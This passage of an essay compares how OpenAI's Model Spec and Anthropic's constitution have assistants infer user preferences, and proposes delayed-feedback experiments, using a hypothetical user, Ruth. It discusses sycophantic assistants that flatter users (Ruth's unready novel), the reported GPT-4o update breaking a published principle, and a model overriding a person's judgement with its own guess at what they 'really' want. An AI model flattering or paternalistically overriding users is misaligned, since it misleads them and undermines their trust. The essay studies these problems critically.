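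Behaviour is also evidence of what a person wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Spec covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of someone's preferences. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model should use that history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request.

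In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects optimising a model for immediate approval, because such a model will fail people in situations they didn't foresee. It also rejects a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The Spec's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility and help the person think about it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

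Anthropic uses its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), to train Claude. The document asks Claude to attend to what a person wants from the exchange, the deeper goal behind it, any standards too obvious to mention, the person's right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. Dependence on the assistant is acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve. One such statement can therefore matter more than many requests for finished code, or in Ruth's case for finished French.

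The two companies differ most over wellbeing. Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, which could give Claude a reason to act that the user has neither stated nor shown. They try to limit this by warning against paternalism and against assuming too much about what users "really" want. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI has the model raise the consideration with the user and let them decide. With the angry email, both approaches would probably lead the model to caution the user and then help send it.

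Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. In a harder case, Ruth has told her assistant to be encouraging, and she gives its praise a thumbs-up every time. She asks whether her novel is ready to send to agents, and it isn't. Her setting and ratings suggest she wants a yes, but her question only makes sense if she wants the truth. Both companies tell their models not to flatter people, so the assistant should presumably keep the encouraging tone and say that the novel needs more work. If she gives that answer a thumbs-down, someone still has to decide whether to train on it.

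Published principles aren't evidence that models follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the GPT-4o update broke a principle OpenAI had already published, and that the company admits its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec either.

### Asking again after a month

A fairer way to judge between the box Ruth ticked and her choices would be to look at what she does or says later, once she has lived with the results. This could be how satisfied she is after a delay, whether she regrets following an answer, or whether she keeps a setting when she has to decide again. Because these measures include both statements and choices, they don't favor either kind of evidence by definition.

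Delayed satisfaction includes consequences that an instant rating leaves out. After Ruth has seen her sister, she can say how good the advice about her was. But by then she may have forgotten most of the conversation, and a happy ending could make poor advice look good. Companies could deal with luck by randomly assigning people to different versions of the assistant and comparing the groups, since good and bad luck should be about equally common across the groups.

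People regret only what they find out about. Someone whose assistant talked her out of apologising may never learn that an apology would have worked. In the number puzzle, many people presumably left sure of a wrong rule and had nothing to regret until somebody told them the answer. Low regret is therefore weak evidence in favour of a flattering assistant, and stronger evidence in favour of one whose mistakes are easy to spot, such as an assistant that writes code.

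Keeping a setting has most of the advantages of a choice as evidence, since the person has seen the real responses and will have to live with more of them. They have also had time to change their mind. But many people never open the settings menu, so a company would have to make everyone choose again rather than treat inaction as approval. Using an assistant can also change what a person wants from it. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic model more after talking to it, so a month of flattery might make Ruth more eager to keep it. She should try both versions in random order and, before deciding, learn how often each one took her side.

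Only people whose statements and early choices conflict can show which is the better guide. Suppose 100 people ask for short answers at sign-up but mostly pick long ones in their first week. Each then gets two weeks of short answers and two weeks of long ones, and decides which to keep. Their statements were the better guide if 70 keep the short answers (95% interval about 61 to 79), and their early choices were if only 30 do.

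If the experiment tested flattery instead of length, it could easily give the opposite result. Ruth finds out within a minute that an answer is too long, so her early choices already reflect most of that drawback. The harm from an assistant that always takes her side could take far longer than a month to affect her.
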